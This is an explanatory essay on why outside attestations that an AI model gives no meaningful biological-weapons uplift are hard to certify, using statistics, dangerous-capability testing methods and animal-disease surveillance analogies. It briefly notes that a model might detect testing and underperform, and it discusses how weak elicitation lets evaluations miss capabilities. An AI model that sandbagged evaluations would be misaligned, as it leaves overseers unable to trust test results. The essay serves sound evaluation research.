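# Why outside findings that an AI gives no meaningful help with biological weapons are hard to certify

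## What a finding of no meaningful uplift claims

A finding of no meaningful uplift means that an AI model gives people little or no help in making a biological weapon beyond what they could get from other sources. Companies that build large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, check for such help before they release a new model and publish a summary of what they found. Much of the detail stays inside the company, so governments, researchers and the public want to know whether an outsider with access to the unpublished material can vouch for the result. An outsider can often vouch for an alarming result, but a reassuring one is harder to confirm, partly because of what it claims.

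Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that every safety framework a leading AI developer had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk. Experts disagree about how large the risk is. Although the United States trains nearly 10,000 new PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Few people have both the skill and the desire to kill on that scale, and the fear is that a model could give the skill to someone who already has the desire.

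### The basic terms

*Uplift* is the increase in a person's ability to complete a harmful task with an AI model, compared with the same person using other available resources. Suppose that 10 in 100 newcomers to biology can finish a laboratory task with the internet alone, and 20 in 100 can finish it with a model as well. The uplift is 10 percentage points as a difference, or 2 as a ratio. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer the ratio in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They call it U and calculate it by dividing the performance of people with the model by the performance of people without it. A U of 1 means the model gives no help. If people without the model never succeed, the denominator is zero and U is infinite, which the researchers treat as a warning that the model has made something newly possible.

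The choice between a ratio and a difference matters when successes are rare. If the success rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, the ratio U is 5, but the difference is only 0.4 percentage points. *Meaningful uplift* is uplift at or above a size that someone has fixed in advance as mattering for risk. Setting that size requires choosing both a scale and a number, and a claim of no meaningful uplift can't be tested unless it states them.

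The *baseline* is whatever the comparison group has to work with, usually the internet without AI models. Anthropic has run trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, which were the baseline. The other had the internet and a version of Claude whose safeguards Anthropic had removed.

Removing safeguards is one part of *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. It matters because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. Anthropic (2026), in the running history of its safety policy, acknowledges that some tests from the policy's first year lacked two basic elicitation techniques: taking several answers and keeping the best, and asking the model to reason in writing before it answers. Anthropic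 thought the omission was unlikely to have hidden much capability.

A *proxy task* is a safe task that stands in for a step in making a weapon. In a small laboratory pilot in 2024, Anthropic had participants carry out basic biology protocols, reasoning that someone who could not manage those would not manage anything worse. Researchers have little choice about using proxy tasks. Building the components of a biological weapon to measure uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The same article describes a Microsoft team that designed 76,000 modified DNA sequences to test whether commercial suppliers would catch them, but made none of them because it had heard that doing so might look like weapons development.

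### Why developers withhold biological results

*Withheld evidence* means test results, transcripts or methods that a developer keeps from the public because they are hazardous or commercially secret. For example, if a tester asks a dangerous question and the model answers it correctly, the developer can publish the score but cannot safely publish the transcript, because it contains the answer. Records of failure are also somewhat hazardous because they show which steps the model still gets wrong and where other kinds of effort would be worthwhile.

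A company also has commercial reasons for secrecy, because the tests sit alongside details of how it trained the model and how its filters work, which competitors would like to have. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, lists public safety, trade secrets, legal duties, and personal privacy among the grounds for redacting the company's periodic Risk Reports. The company promises to note each redaction and give a brief reason, but warns that the reason will often be very general.

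An outside reader mostly gets a conclusion and an outline of how the company reached it. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that much adversarial testing is done in private and reaches the public as terse summaries that nobody could reproduce. MCNAIR, a group that assessed the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, found that most of the company's reassuring judgment rested on exercises with human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. An outside reader can see how few experts there were but can't tell whether they saw enough. The developer also has a financial stake in the answer.

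This creates demand for a *verifier*, an outside person or body that tests the model or examines the withheld evidence and reports a conclusion. The verifier's public statement is an *attestation*. Readers must rely on it instead of checking the evidence themselves, so its wording matters a great deal. There is some precedent outside biology. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of an Anthropic Risk Report that deals with AI automating research and published its review (METR, 2026). Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic must commission this kind of review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Dangerous ability in biology does not by itself trigger this requirement, but the trust that oversees the company can ask for a review on any subject.

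### Four things a verifier might say

A verifier who reports finding uplift claims only that somebody did better with the model on at least one task, under at least one set of conditions. Anthropic could claim this after its planning trials, in which biodefence experts gave much higher marks to participants who had Claude 4 models and found far fewer critical failures in their plans. But a written plan is a long way from a weapon, and Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies. To claim *meaningful* uplift, which is a *rule-in*, the verifier has to compare the size of the uplift with a threshold chosen beforehand.

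The statement "we found no uplift in our tests" describes the results of those tests. In Anthropic's 2024 pilot, which had eight participants, those with Claude did no better than those with the internet. But both groups did surprisingly well, which left the model little room to help, and Anthropic concluded that the pilot gave no strong evidence in either direction. "We found no uplift" was still accurate, but it would have been just as accurate if the model had been dangerous. Larger studies can also produce a *null result*, meaning no statistically significant difference between the groups, as a 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices did.

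A verifier who says "we cannot rule it out" is describing their own knowledge. Anthropic took this position when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Scores had risen so much that the company could no longer confidently exclude help to people with basic scientific training, so it switched on stronger safeguards as a precaution. It did not claim that the model gave such help. OpenAI and Google also tightened their safeguards that year because they could no longer exclude help to people with little scientific background, according to Hindustan Times. Readers can take "we cannot rule it out" as an accusation or a formality, because even someone who has never tested the model can say it truthfully. The statement becomes informative when the verifier adds what they examined and what result would have let them exclude the danger.

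A verifier who claims to have ruled out meaningful uplift, a claim called a *rule-out*, is predicting that a certain kind of person attempting a certain task will not gain more than a certain amount from the model. A later user who gains more than that would prove the verifier wrong, but would not disprove a verifier's report of only having found no uplift.

The most common mistake in reading these results is to treat "we found no meaningful uplift" as "we ruled it out." Suppose the verifier has decided that a gain of 15 percentage points would be meaningful, and runs two trials, one large and one small. In both, people with the model do 3 points better, and neither difference is statistically significant. The large trial's confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with its data, runs from 5 points worse to 11 points better. The small trial's interval runs from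 25 points worse to 31 points better. The large trial is therefore evidence against a 15-point gain, at least for its own participants and task, but the small one is compatible with a gain of twice that. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues ask researchers with non-significant results to run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude effects beyond limits set in advance, before they claim that a model is safe.

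### What a rule-out has to name

Someone could check this rule-out: "As of November 1, 2026, this model raises the share of people with an undergraduate science degree who can complete laboratory task X in eight weeks by less than 10 percentage points, compared with the internet without AI models." It specifies a user, a task, a baseline, a size of effect and a date. The wording is clumsy, but any shorter version would lose some of that detail.

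If a report of no meaningful uplift leaves out who used the model, readers may mistake a result about novices for a result about everyone. Cassidy Nelson, of the Centre for Long-term Resilience in London, told Hindustan Times that people with an advanced degree in biology might have better chances of gaining from a model than people with no scientific background. That is a reasonable guess, since experts can spot bad answers that novices often miss, but a trial that recruited only novices could not show whether it is right.

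A finding has to name the task it covers because making a weapon involves a long series of different activities, and a model may be good at some and useless at others. Most tests cover designing and producing a pathogen in a laboratory. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer that the operational side of an attack is less well understood. A verifier who has seen only laboratory tests has no grounds to attest to a finding about planning or logistics.

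Choosing a baseline is harder than it looks. Search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results, so "the internet" already includes some AI unless the experimenters block it. A verifier could also compare the new model with the previous one, on the argument that everybody already has the previous one, but small gains can then add up. Suppose that each of five successive models raises the success rate by 4 points over its predecessor, and that 10 points counts as meaningful. Each model would be found to give no meaningful uplift, yet the success rate would end up 20 points higher than when the series began. A baseline fixed at one date avoids this drift, but it measures what AI as a whole has added since then, and a developer might fairly reply that withholding its own model would not remove that gain.

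AI companies' published commitments mostly describe the size of uplift in words rather than numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that OpenAI has promised to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and Anthropic whether its models "significantly help", and the companies' methods of measuring this don't allow comparison. The researchers suggest planning studies around the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold improvement as an example. Someone who thinks even a handful of additional capable attackers is intolerable will want a much lower threshold, and will need a much larger study to rule out an effect of that size.

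The date of an attestation also matters. Four new leading models with better biological capabilities came out in the six months that the non-profit Active Site took to publish its laboratory trial. An attestation about one model does not apply to the next, and it can become outdated even for the model it covers, since people keep finding better prompts and tools after the tests end.

### CB-1 and CB-2

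Developers tie their safeguards to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stated protections. A rule-out is the judgment that a model has not reached such a threshold, so it affects which protections the model gets. Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model meets it if it can "significantly help" individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For such models Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users only, continual testing of the filters, and security against theft of the model. CB-2 concerns novel weapons with the potential for harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model meets it if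 it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now a barrier, so that a well-resourced team could go from design to deployment without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic would then apply protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses. It also recommends that the whole industry have security good enough to frustrate well-funded attackers, but it does not commit to meeting that standard alone.

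CB-2 is much better specified than CB-1 on the five items. Its footnotes describe a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes, put the number of specialists in the hundreds, and set the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This wording dates from May 2026, when Anthropic revised the threshold. CB-1 specifies a user and a task, but it gives no baseline and no number for "significantly".

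In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the models on September 1, Anthropic ruled in CB-1 and, "with some uncertainty", ruled out CB-2. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, it wrote that it would *treat* the new model as having CB-1 capabilities, which could reflect either precaution or proof. It ruled out CB-2 because Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had led it to rule out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. So for Anthropic's leading models, the reassuring claim that still needs certifying is about expert teams and novel weapons.

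These judgments affect users directly. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with two levels of protection, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and organisations doing biomedical research have to apply for the less restricted Mythos. The public version's filters redirect most biology research tasks to another model, Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A mistaken rule-in would extend such obstacles to harmless research, while a mistaken rule-out could leave a dangerous capability with too little protection. Anthropic can also add safeguards when a model doesn't reach a threshold, as it did when it gave Opus 5.5 an expanded set of biological protections despite judging that the model fell short of CB-2.

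In November 2026, Anthropic again declined to trigger CB-2, this time for Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with the decision but objected that the scores had risen again and that Anthropic had not made clear how high they would have to be to trigger CB-2. An outside verifier who endorsed the same conclusion would face the same objection, however much withheld evidence they had read.

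## Why one success proves more than many failures

A single case can support the claim that a model gives uplift. The verifier needs to find one person who does better on at least one task with the model than they would have done without it, and to check that the model's help was correct and that the person could not easily have found it elsewhere. But the claim that a model gives no meaningful uplift covers every user of the stated kind, every prompt they might write, every tool they might connect to the model and every route they might take through the task. A verifier can try only some of these and has to infer the rest.

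Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls this an "evidence-of-absence problem". A capable model can take almost any input and produce almost any output, so no finite set of tests covers everything that could go wrong. Aviation regulators face a similar task when they aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but Navaie points out that AI researchers lack the regulators' long records of how often things fail and their knowledge of what the failures look like.

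The problem also arises within a single trial. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies. One said that researchers have to restrict participants to a particular route to harm to be able to study anything at all, and that finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others. Finding uplift on that one route would be enough to show that the model can help.

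### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that tests can establish lower bounds on what a model can do. A model that has completed a task can do at least that much, even if it later fails. The bound may still be a poor guide to real attacks. If a model correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions, it will probably answer about 60% of further questions from that set, but attackers don't draw their problems from a standard set. They may get much more out of the model by trying approaches that the testers never considered.

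A failed test does not set an upper limit on what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having an ability) from performance (displaying it). A model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the tester prompted it poorly, and the score can be the same in both cases. According to Barnett and Thiergart, testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's full ability.

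Computer security provides an example. When OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo was first tested on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, it exploited only 5% of one class of software flaws. Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. A verifier who had attested after the first test that the model was weak at this task would have been badly wrong.

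Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could, in principle, assess misuse by people. An attacker can use only the abilities they can draw out of a model. If testers who are better at this than the attacker still can't draw out a dangerous ability, the attacker probably can't either. Testers can gain an advantage by using a version without safety training, or by training the model further on the dangerous task. They lose much of that advantage if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They may also outperform an amateur without matching a government.

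In 2024 the two researchers thought that existing tests were extremely likely to fall short of this standard. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still described current tests as insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. But the exception for misuse replaces the claim that nobody can get dangerous help from a model with the narrower claim that nobody with certain means can, which a verifier has some hope of supporting.

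### How far one result should move a belief

A test that fails to find a dangerous capability is still evidence that the model lacks it, and Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how strong that evidence is. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has the capability. The test comes back positive for 60% of the models that have it (the test's sensitivity) and 5% of those that don't (its false-alarm rate).

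If a verifier tests 200 models, half of which have a dangerous capability, it might get 60 positive results from the dangerous half and 5 from the harmless half. Since 60 of the 65 positives are real, a positive result raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 50% to 92%. Of the 135 models that test negative, 40 are dangerous, so a negative result lowers the probability only to 30%. Few people would release a model that passed the test but still had a 30% chance of being dangerous.

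The next table repeats the calculation for better tests, keeping the starting probability at 50% and the false-alarm rate at 5%.

| Sensitivity | Probability after a positive result | Probability after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92% | 30% |
| 80% | 94% | 17% |
| 95% | 95% | 5% |
| 99% | 95% | 1% |

Making a test more sensitive barely strengthens a positive result as evidence, but it greatly strengthens a negative one. A verifier can therefore report a danger using a mediocre test, but to report safety they need an excellent test and have to show that it is excellent.

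The starting probability matters as well. After a negative result on the 60% test, a reader who began at 80% should still be at 63%, and a reader who began at 10% should be at about 4%. The second reader may feel reassured by the test, but most of that reassurance comes from the low starting probability.

The sensitivity a test needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's research laboratory, considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Starting from even odds, this regulator should approve a release only if the evidence makes the model at least 100 times more likely to be safe than unsafe. If the test has a 5% false-alarm rate, a single negative result meets that standard only if the test's sensitivity is at least about 99%.

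Verifiers can't just assume a detection rate. Kaur recommends measuring it with a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. If testers run their procedure on the reference model ten times and find the capability six times, they can roughly estimate the detection rate at 60%. Developers often build such models, but almost none publish the detection rate, and Kaur argues that nobody can weigh a negative result without it. Even a measured rate may be too high if the model under test detects testing and underperforms in response.

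### Repeating a test

A verifier can compensate well for a weak test by repeating it, if the errors are independent. A second negative result from a 60% test lowers the probability from 30% to 15%, and a third lowers it to 7%.

But the errors are often not independent. Suppose the test misses 40 of every 100 dangerous models, 35 of them because the testers never let the models use tools. A second team with the same habit will miss the same 35, plus perhaps one of the five the first team missed by bad luck. The second negative result then lowers the probability that the model is dangerous only from 30% to 28%. The two teams can honestly report that they reached the same conclusion separately, and a reader might take this for strong confirmation, although the two results together are hardly stronger evidence than the first alone.

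The same mistake can occur within a single team. If an expert sends a model a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the previous reply, Kaur counts them as one trial. A second trial requires someone else to start from the beginning without knowing what the first person tried.

### No significant difference and no meaningful difference

In trials with human participants, a negative result is usually a null result. The standard significance test assumes that there is no difference and measures how surprising the data would be if that were true. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, points out that the resulting p-value can be evidence against this assumption but never for it.

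Sensitivity matters here too, where it is called statistical power. If researchers choose a study's size to give it an 80% chance of detecting some effect, they will get a null result 20% of the time when that effect is real, as Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) explain in *Replication of null results*. With fewer participants, they will miss the effect more often. Someone who wanted a null result could therefore nearly always get one by running a very small study.

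The equivalence tests that Vaccaro and colleagues ask for reverse the starting assumption. Researchers assume there is a difference big enough to matter and have to find data that contradict this. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends that they first set a margin based on the smallest effect they would care about, then run the study and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference. They can claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. They use 90% because the method combines two tests, one for each end of the interval, each with a 5% chance of error.

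Drug regulators have used this method for decades. To show that two products deliver a drug equivalently, a manufacturer needs the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between them to fall entirely within 0.80 to 1.25 (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*).

A verifier of uplift has a slightly easier task, because only the upper end of the confidence interval matters for safety. An attestation doesn't have to rule out that the model made people worse at biology. But excluding small gains still takes many participants. Suppose that 10% of people complete a task without the model and that the model adds nothing. To have an 80% chance of excluding a gain of 10 percentage points, researchers need about 110 people in each group. Halving the margin quadruples the number of people needed, so excluding a gain of 5 points takes about 450 per group, and excluding a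 gain of 2 points takes about 2,800.

A large replication project in cancer research repeated 15 experiments that had found no effect. It counted 11 of the repeats as successes because both the original result and the new one were non-significant. Pawel and colleagues re-examined the same data with equivalence tests. Even with a generous margin of 0.74 standard deviations, only 4 of the 15 pairs supported the absence of a meaningful effect, and the others were inconclusive. To get back to 11, they would have had to dismiss effects of more than two standard deviations as too small to matter, which is absurd. Two null results in a row can therefore leave a question as open as it was before. Likewise, whether the null result of the 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices is reassuring depends on its confidence interval.

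### No successes in n attempts

Sometimes a verifier has no comparison group and just counts how often the model, or a person using it, succeeds at something dangerous. If the true success rate is *p*, the probability of no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* attempts with no successes, the verifier can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*. After 300 failures and no successes, the upper bound is 1%. The approximation is good when *n* is above 30 or so. For *n* = 8 it gives 37.5%, while the exact answer is 31%.

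These bounds are weaker than they sound. Kaur applies the calculation to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would still give no harmful answers to the 520 prompts 59% of the time. Testers would need nearly 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%. Even a rate of one in 1,000 is not reassuring if an attacker can keep trying, since 1,000 independent attempts would give them a 63% chance of at least one success.

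The rule also assumes that the attempts are independent, but testers tend to write many variations on a few ideas. Kaur uses a standard correction for this. If 520 prompts come in families of 25, and results within each family are only mildly correlated, the prompts carry about as much information as 150 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

More seriously, the bound applies only to attempts like those in the sample. Kaur describes an extreme case in which the requests that work are very rare in the test set but make up nearly everything that attackers send. The testers might then see no successes while the attackers succeed almost every time. Real attackers behave a little like this, because they search for a request that works and then reuse or share it. If a verifier has seen 300 failures by novices typing plain questions, the 1% bound holds only for that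 kind of attempt. It doesn't cover people who give the model a search engine or have a friend with a biology degree, and increasing *n* doesn't change that.

Kaur nevertheless argues that many failures sometimes prove more than one success, by comparing two hypotheses about how often a model produces harmful answers, one rate being half the other. If the higher rate is 1%, seeing no harmful answers in 520 prompts favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14, while seeing exactly one changes the odds by a factor of only 7. These figures are correct, but the single harmful answer also favours the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would have produced about five. With 520 prompts, the two results favour different hypotheses, and the absence of harmful answers is the stronger evidence, only if the higher rate is between about one in 750 and one in 375. Below that range, the single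 harmful answer is the stronger evidence.

This argument is useful for estimating how often something happens, such as how often a developer's filters let a harmful answer through, but it doesn't help much in determining whether a capability exists. Kaur agrees that a reproduced success answers that second question in a way that no number of failures can.

### How vets certify that a disease is absent

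Animal health authorities routinely certify that a disease is absent, because countries want to know that the animals they import are free of it. OIE's *Animal Health Surveillance* (2022), a chapter in the code of the world body for animal health, acknowledges that science can't give absolute certainty that an infection is absent. To demonstrate freedom from an infection, a country has to show, at a chosen level of confidence, that the infection is present in less than a specified proportion of animals, if it is present at all.

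Vets call that proportion the *design prevalence*. *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring*, a study of a disease of sheep and goats, explains that if the design prevalence is 10%, up to 10% of the population could still be infected even when nobody finds a case.

Surveillance for the fox tapeworm, a parasite that can cause fatal liver disease in people, is an example. Finland, Ireland, Northern Ireland and Norway may require treatment of dogs entering their territory as long as they keep showing that their wild animals are free of the parasite. Under European rules, their surveillance must be able to detect the parasite with 95% confidence if at least 1% of animals are infected. Rusinà and Zancanaro (2026), in *Annual assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2026*, checked the four countries' methods and their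 data on individual samples. All four met the requirements, and none found an infected animal.

The number of animals a country has to test follows from the rule of three, adjusted for infections the test misses. The assessors assume a sensitivity of 78%, so if 1% of foxes are infected, each test has a 0.78% chance of coming back positive. Dividing 3 by 0.0078 gives about 385. The exact calculation in *Assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2017* gave 383 for one country, which tested 696. The requirement rose to 393 when the assessors tried a sensitivity of 76% as a worst case, and it would be about 1,000 at 30%. A survey needs far fewer samples if it only has to rule out a higher prevalence. For African swine fever on an island in Timor-Leste, *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* put the requirement at 29 samples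 because the survey was designed to exclude a prevalence of 10%.

The laboratories also have to show that they would detect the parasite if it were there. In Finland, staff add a known number of tapeworm eggs to some samples as controls and test them alongside the real ones. In 2025 they detected the parasite in 28 of 29 controls, and if a control fails they repeat the whole batch. Norway varies the dose, and between 2015 and 2025 its laboratory detected 76% of samples with five eggs and 93% of those with a whole worm. A test can therefore be very sensitive to heavy infections but noticeably less sensitive to light ones. Similarly, an AI test that reliably detects an obvious capability might do worse with a subtle one.

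Sensitivity can also fall outside the laboratory. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* describes a blood test for a cattle disease that had a sensitivity of 83% in experiments but 59% in an early field study in Bulgaria. Later field trials in Serbia and North Macedonia found 75–80%. A survey planned around 80% would have needed over a third more animals if the true figure had been 59%. A verifier runs a similar risk by measuring sensitivity on an easy reference model and assuming that it holds for a different model with different testers.

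Under the rules for declaring a country free of an animal disease, one confirmed infection normally cancels the claim, however many animals have tested negative. The World Organisation for Animal Health (OIE) also tells countries to give older results less weight. A country may skip sampling if it has had no cases for at least 25 years and meets several other conditions, including that infected animals would probably show recognisable signs. Malta doesn't have to test for the fox tapeworm because it has no wild red foxes. An inability argument for an AI model similarly depends on showing that the model lacks something a harmful outcome would require.

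Verifiers of AI models can copy much of this, including the threshold, the confidence level, the controls and the expiry of old results, but the sample will be harder to copy. Finland can estimate that it has about 366,000 foxes and raccoon dogs and take samples from across the country. Nobody can take a random sample of the ways people might use a model, because no list of them exists. Attackers, unlike foxes, might also study the tests and change their behaviour to defeat them. An attestation about a model can be as precise as a certificate of freedom from disease only if the verifier first says which attempts it covers.

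### When a positive result is wrong

Positive results can also mislead. If the false-alarm rate in the earlier example were 40% instead of 5%, a positive result would raise the probability only from 50% to 60%. A rate that high is plausible, because a grader with little expertise might accept a confident but wrong answer, or the model might have repeated something from the first page of search results, which is no uplift.

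Disease surveys have the same problem. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* sets out how many positive tests a survey can have before its organisers must drop the claim that an infection's prevalence is below 1%. In one calculation, a survey of 500 people could have up to 14 positives and still support the claim, because some would be false. Organisers who expect too many false positives may declare a region free of the infection when it isn't, while those who expect too few may refuse to declare it free when it is.

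But a verifier can check a doubtful positive, because there is a particular answer to examine. They can run the prompt again, show the answer to a second expert, look for the same information online or have a laboratory try a safe version of the step. Suppose this second check has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and its errors are independent of the first test's. If it also comes back positive, the probability that the first result was correct rises from 60% to 97%. With a doubtful negative, there is no such answer to examine. The verifier can read the transcripts and may notice that the testers did a poor job, but somebody has to repeat the search to learn what better testers would have found.

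The objection does limit what a single success can establish. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* warns that survey organisers can conclude that prevalence is below their threshold if every test is negative, but can't conclude that it is above the threshold from one positive. Similarly, one checked success shows that a model can give dangerous help, but showing that the uplift is *meaningful* requires measuring its size. To show that uplift is above a threshold of 10 percentage points, a verifier needs a confidence interval that lies entirely above 10, which can take as large a trial as showing that uplift is below it. Positive evidence therefore has a greater advantage in showing that a capability exists than in showing how much difference it makes.

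### Whether anything could disprove the risk

The other objection is that if critics can blame every negative result on weak elicitation, no result could show that a model is safe. Developers might then reasonably stop paying attention to claims that it is dangerous.

This complaint is fair for some versions of the claim, since no series of tests could refute the statement that somebody, somehow, might get dangerous help from a model. But negative results still count as evidence. The verifier in the original example starts at 50%. They have a 32.5% chance of a positive result, which would raise their estimate to 92%, and a 67.5% chance of a negative result, which would lower it to 30%. Weighted by their chances, the two possible estimates average 50%, and this average always equals the starting estimate. Anyone who would be more worried after a positive result must therefore be at least slightly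 less worried after a negative one, so a critic who treats successes as alarming and failures as meaningless is being inconsistent.

The critic can consistently say that the failures count for *little* because the test had low sensitivity, but others can check that claim. The critic should be able to name the prompt, tool or kind of user that the testers left out. The testers can then include it, and if they still find nothing, the critic should become less worried. Navaie borrows a similar idea from the philosopher Karl Popper, that researchers should treat a safety claim as a conjecture and put it through severe tests. A pass gives people good reason to be more confident in a model if the test would very probably have exposed a dangerous capability, but not if the test would have missed it anyway.

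Kaur also disagrees that safety tests are close to worthless, but accepts that some dangers are too rare for them to detect reliably. Even a clean result on 100,000 prompts would be weak evidence against a harmful answer that appears less than about once in 70,000 attempts. Kaur advises looking for other kinds of evidence instead of building a bigger benchmark.

The demand for a falsifiable claim also applies to developers. On CB-2, thezvi objected that outsiders could not tell what evidence would change Anthropic's mind. A critic who won't say what result would reassure them is open to the same complaint.

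## Which tasks make a failure reassuring

Anyone who wants to decide in advance what result would reassure them has to choose the task first. A model's failure is good evidence that it gives its users no meaningful help if the task is easy, every route to a weapon requires it, and the users have no other way to complete it. A model that fails at a very difficult task may still be able to help with an easier route to the same harm.

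A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if nobody can cause the harm without completing a certain step, and any model able to help with that step would pass the test. A model that fails then can't help with a step that everyone must complete. A pass doesn't show that a model can give meaningful help, because it may still be useless at the other steps. A pass is alarming only if the task is so close to the harmful activity that success at the task makes success at the activity likely.

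*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses two structures to describe computer attacks, and both also apply to biology. In an AND-gate, the attacker has to get through every stage, so their chance of success is the product of their chances at each stage. In an OR-gate, the attacker needs to succeed at only one of several branches. Suppose a novice using a model has an 80% chance of getting through each of four stages and a 5% chance at a fifth. Their chance of completing all five is 2%, and it would rise only to 2.6% if the model made one of the easier stages certain. A verifier who can show that the model gives no help at the 5% stage has settled most of the question. Now suppose there are two separate routes, one with a 2% chance of success and the other with 40%. A novice who tries both has a 41% chance of success, and would still have a 40% chance if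 the 2% route were proved hopeless.

The user also has to need the model's help with the step. Every laboratory route requires a laboratory, but a model's failure to explain how to set one up isn't reassuring if the user already works in one.

| Task | What a pass supports | What a failure supports |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz on textbook biology | Very little, since the answers are in books | The model probably can't help with harder work either |
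| Easy step that every route requires and the user can't manage alone | The model has cleared a low bar | Strong evidence against meaningful uplift for that user |
| Hard step that every route requires and the user can't manage alone | The model may have removed a real barrier | Good evidence, if the testers got the model's best performance |
| Hard step on one route among several | Concern about that route | Little, since the user can take another route |
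| Hard, realistic task covering most of a route | Strong grounds for alarm | Little, since an easier route or partial help may be enough |
| Task that no route requires | Little | Almost nothing |

Some real tests come close to the last row. Ho and Berg (2025) discuss one in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. The test's designers insert artificial errors into published laboratory protocols and ask the model to find them. An attacker could look up the correct version, so it is unclear what passing or failing the test indicates about risk.

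The table also assumes that a model which fails an easy task will fail harder ones. This is usually true of people, but models are less predictable. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, tested seven models on choosing specialised biology software. Many scored at or near 80% when simply asked for a tool with a certain function. All seven did worse when they had to work out what a realistic scenario required, and refusals didn't account for the whole drop. When the researchers had models operate two of the tools, the failures often came from mishandled data or from the demands of working without supervision. A person working with the model might have corrected such mistakes, so a failure by a model working alone is weaker evidence about what the two could do together.

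### The inability argument

The best argument for certifying that a model lacks a dangerous capability is an *inability argument*, which tries to show that the model is safe because it can't do what a harmful outcome would require. This is one kind of safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

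An inability argument has to hold even if the developer gives the model away with every restriction removed. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) compares it to arguing that a robber won't steal a diamond because the robber is an infant. A developer who relies on filters and monitoring is making a different argument, that the robber is in jail, and it fails if the robber escapes.

To make the argument, a red team (people who play the part of attackers) first lists the ways someone could use the model to cause the harm. It then designs proxy tasks that any model able to carry out those strategies could also do. Testers train the model on human demonstrations of the tasks and check that it still fails. The developer must also argue that this training would have brought out the ability if it existed, that the model will remain incapable while it is in use, and that the red team is about as good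 as real attackers at finding ways to do harm.

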